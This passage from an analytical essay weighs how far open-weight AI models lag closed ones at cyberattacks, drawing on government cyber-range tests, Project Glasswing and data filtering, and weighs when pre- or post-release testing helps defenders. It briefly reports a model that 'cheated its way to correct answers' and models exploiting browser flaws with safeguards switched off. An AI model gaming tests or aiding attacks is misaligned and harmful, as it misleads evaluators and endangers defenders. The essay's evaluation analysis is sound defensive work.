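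AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once its weights were public, but no estimate of its lag in months seems to have appeared. In the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 got an average of six steps further than GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 completed it once, about three months later, but the best closed models are much more reliable. The lag is therefore short if an attacker needs only one success, and longer if the attacker needs a reliable model.

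The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in its own simulated attacks. Closed models began to complete them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open model to do so, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

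Anthropic tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the lag at 6 to 7 months on its index of cyber capability, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

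| Test | Open model | Closed models it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Attacks on Chrome | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Index of cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | The best at the time | 6 to 7 months |

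Anthropic sells a rival product, but Z.ai's own figures also show GLM-5.3 close to the best closed models at finding flaws. The same figures show it further behind at exploiting flaws. It scored 54.4% on one test, while Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Some test scores may exaggerate what a model can do with unfamiliar software. When Irregular planted flaws in public code, GLM-5.3 used its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it is unclear whether using remembered code makes the lag look shorter or longer.

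### Warnings from closed models

Because of the lag, evaluators who test a closed model can warn defenders about an open model that doesn't exist yet. AISI gave such a warning in December 2026, after testing closed models on Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, and a typical run with the newer model cost $168.

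The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. It cited a lag of 4 to 6 months and said open models would probably have similar abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test falls well short of a real attack on a guarded company, because nobody was watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the NCSC's advice, which includes removing unnecessary internet connections and keeping tested backups, is worth following even if the forecast is wrong by a year.

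A closed-model test can't show exactly what the next open model will do. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long attack, so some abilities may arrive well before others. It also can't show what an attacker might add by retraining an open model. Defenders get the full benefit of the lag only if they can use the closed model, or hear about its abilities, as soon as it appears.

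Even so, these warnings reduce what defenders gain by testing the open model. In the earlier example with capable attackers and severe harm, the expected harm was 60 units. Suppose warnings from closed models already prevent 20% of that harm, and testing the open model after release would raise this to 22%. The extra test would prevent 1.2 units of harm, which is less than its assumed cost of 2 units. It would be worthwhile only if it cost less or led to a defence that the closed-model tests had missed.

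Testing after release also comes too late to change the model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on July 8, by which time anyone could have had the model for three weeks. Software companies can still use such results to learn what to repair, and network teams can use them to learn what to watch for. The results are also the only way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which helps defenders estimate how long they have after the next closed-model warning.

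### What a developer can change before release

A developer who finds a danger can delay the release, but a short delay may not achieve much. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, according to eWeek. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards against misuse. Two weeks is also too short for most outside defenders to prepare.

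Moonshot went ahead with Kimi K3 after the British and American governments had published their test results, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss contributed to its decision to release the model. There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling an open-weight release because a worst-case test found a serious danger. The earlier calculation set s at 0.9 for a developer willing to withhold a dangerous model, but nobody has yet shown that an open-weight developer would do so.

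Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch without documents on topics related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about such threats. The models resisted this far better than models protected by methods applied after training, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

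However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious weakness, because giving gpt-oss a web browser was one of the two changes that most improved its biology scores. The experiment also used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi K3. Filtering could still make a novice more dependent on finding and recognising good sources.

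A developer has to choose what to filter from the training data before training a model, so testing the finished model comes too late unless the developer is willing to retrain it. Tests of an earlier model can guide that choice. Filtering is less promising for cybersecurity because ordinary programming skill is so useful for hacking. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber abilities emerged during the later stages of training, so removing documents about hacking from the original data might not have prevented them.

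Some developers instead try to make finished weights resist retraining, but *TamperBench* (2026) found that current methods largely fail under systematic testing.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

The best-documented attempt to use early knowledge is Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

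Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but if that average includes only the flaws already fixed, the true average is longer.

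In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. His first complaint is weaker than his second, because Anthropic was only a few weeks into the 90 days that developers normally get before a flaw becomes public, and it may have missed fixes that nobody announced. But nearly all the numbers come from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for building powerful models and handling them responsibly.

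Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers already had tools just as good, and restricting this one gave defenders less of a head start. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was ahead at carrying out a long attack, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

Any head start Glasswing gave defenders was short. If a comparable open model arrives after four months, or about 120 days, only the flaws that defenders report in the first 30 days will have had the full 90 days for repair. If it arrives after seven months, defenders can report flaws during the first 120 days and still leave 90 days for repair, so the three extra months give them four times as long to search.

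Users then have to install the fixes, and delay has become more dangerous. In another Anthropic test that Kumari describes, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a working attack by combining a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known flaw. The work took eight hours, cost about $20 and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days.

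The number of flaws fixed also overstates the harm prevented, because an intruder may need only one. Suppose a network has ten serious flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding and using each. The chance of a break-in is 97%. If defenders fix eight of the ten, it falls to 51%, so repairing 80% of the flaws reduces the danger by a little under half. Fixing the last two as well would force the attacker to find another way in, so the last few repairs can matter more than the first few.

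Glasswing shows that some defenders can act on early knowledge within weeks. It doesn't show how many attacks they have prevented, and nobody seems to have compared attacks on software the project repaired with attacks on similar software it didn't repair.

### Whether broad access helps defenders in cybersecurity

The industry letter of July 24, 2026, which 235 companies had signed by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), argues for giving everyone capable models. According to the letter, relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

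In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He took the letter to assume that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejected that assumption and thought broad access was at least as likely to help attackers more.

Evidence from cybersecurity gives both sides some support. Hugging Face used open models to investigate a break-in when closed ones refused, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. Companies can also use these models to search their own code and fix the flaws they find. But if everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start searching before defenders have fixed anything. Glasswing gave defenders access first, and the letter's case for broad access is compatible with giving them access before a model's full release.

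For cyberattacks, s is therefore clearly above zero. The 0.2 used in the earlier examples seems plausible for well-maintained software whose users install updates quickly, but is probably too high for old equipment that nobody maintains. Most of the benefit comes from testing closed models early and repairing the software they can attack. Testing an open model before release adds much only if the developer might hold it back or give defenders several months of access first. After release, testing is useful mainly when it reveals an attack that the closed-model tests missed.

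### Why biology takes longer

Amodei's main example of an imbalance between attackers and defenders is biology. He worries that sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Making enough doses and giving them to people took much longer, even with enormous government spending.

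For now, the difficulty of laboratory work gives defenders time that they don't have in cybersecurity, where an attack can begin the day a model is released. If attackers had to wait six months after the first closed model for an open one, and then spend a year in the laboratory, a warning from the closed model would give defenders 18 months. If better models shortened the laboratory work to a month, defenders would have seven months.

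How much defenders can do in that time depends on which defense they are working on. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could update their checks fairly quickly if a test showed which dangerous orders they were missing. A health agency could improve its monitoring for new outbreaks within a year or two, and even a partly finished system might catch one sooner. A vaccine, however, protects nobody until it is finished, and defenders may not know which virus to prepare for.

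Much of this preparation doesn't depend on testing a particular model. Governments already have reasons to improve outbreak detection, stockpile protective equipment and develop treatments that work against many diseases. A worrying test result might persuade them to spend more, which could be valuable, but there seems to be no public example of a health agency changing its plans because of a test on an open-weight model. The known responses come from AI companies, such as OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High.

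Amodei argues for testing before release because biological defence is slow. That slowness also weakens the case for testing afterwards, because if a vaccine takes years, a warning that arrives after the weights are public can't speed it up much. For models already released, s in biology is therefore probably well below 0.2 over the following year, and most of it would come from better checks on DNA orders. It could rise over several years if governments used the warning to build lasting defences. Before release, s could be much higher than in cybersecurity if the developer acts on a bad result, because withholding a dangerous model or filtering its training data prevents harm that nobody could repair quickly.
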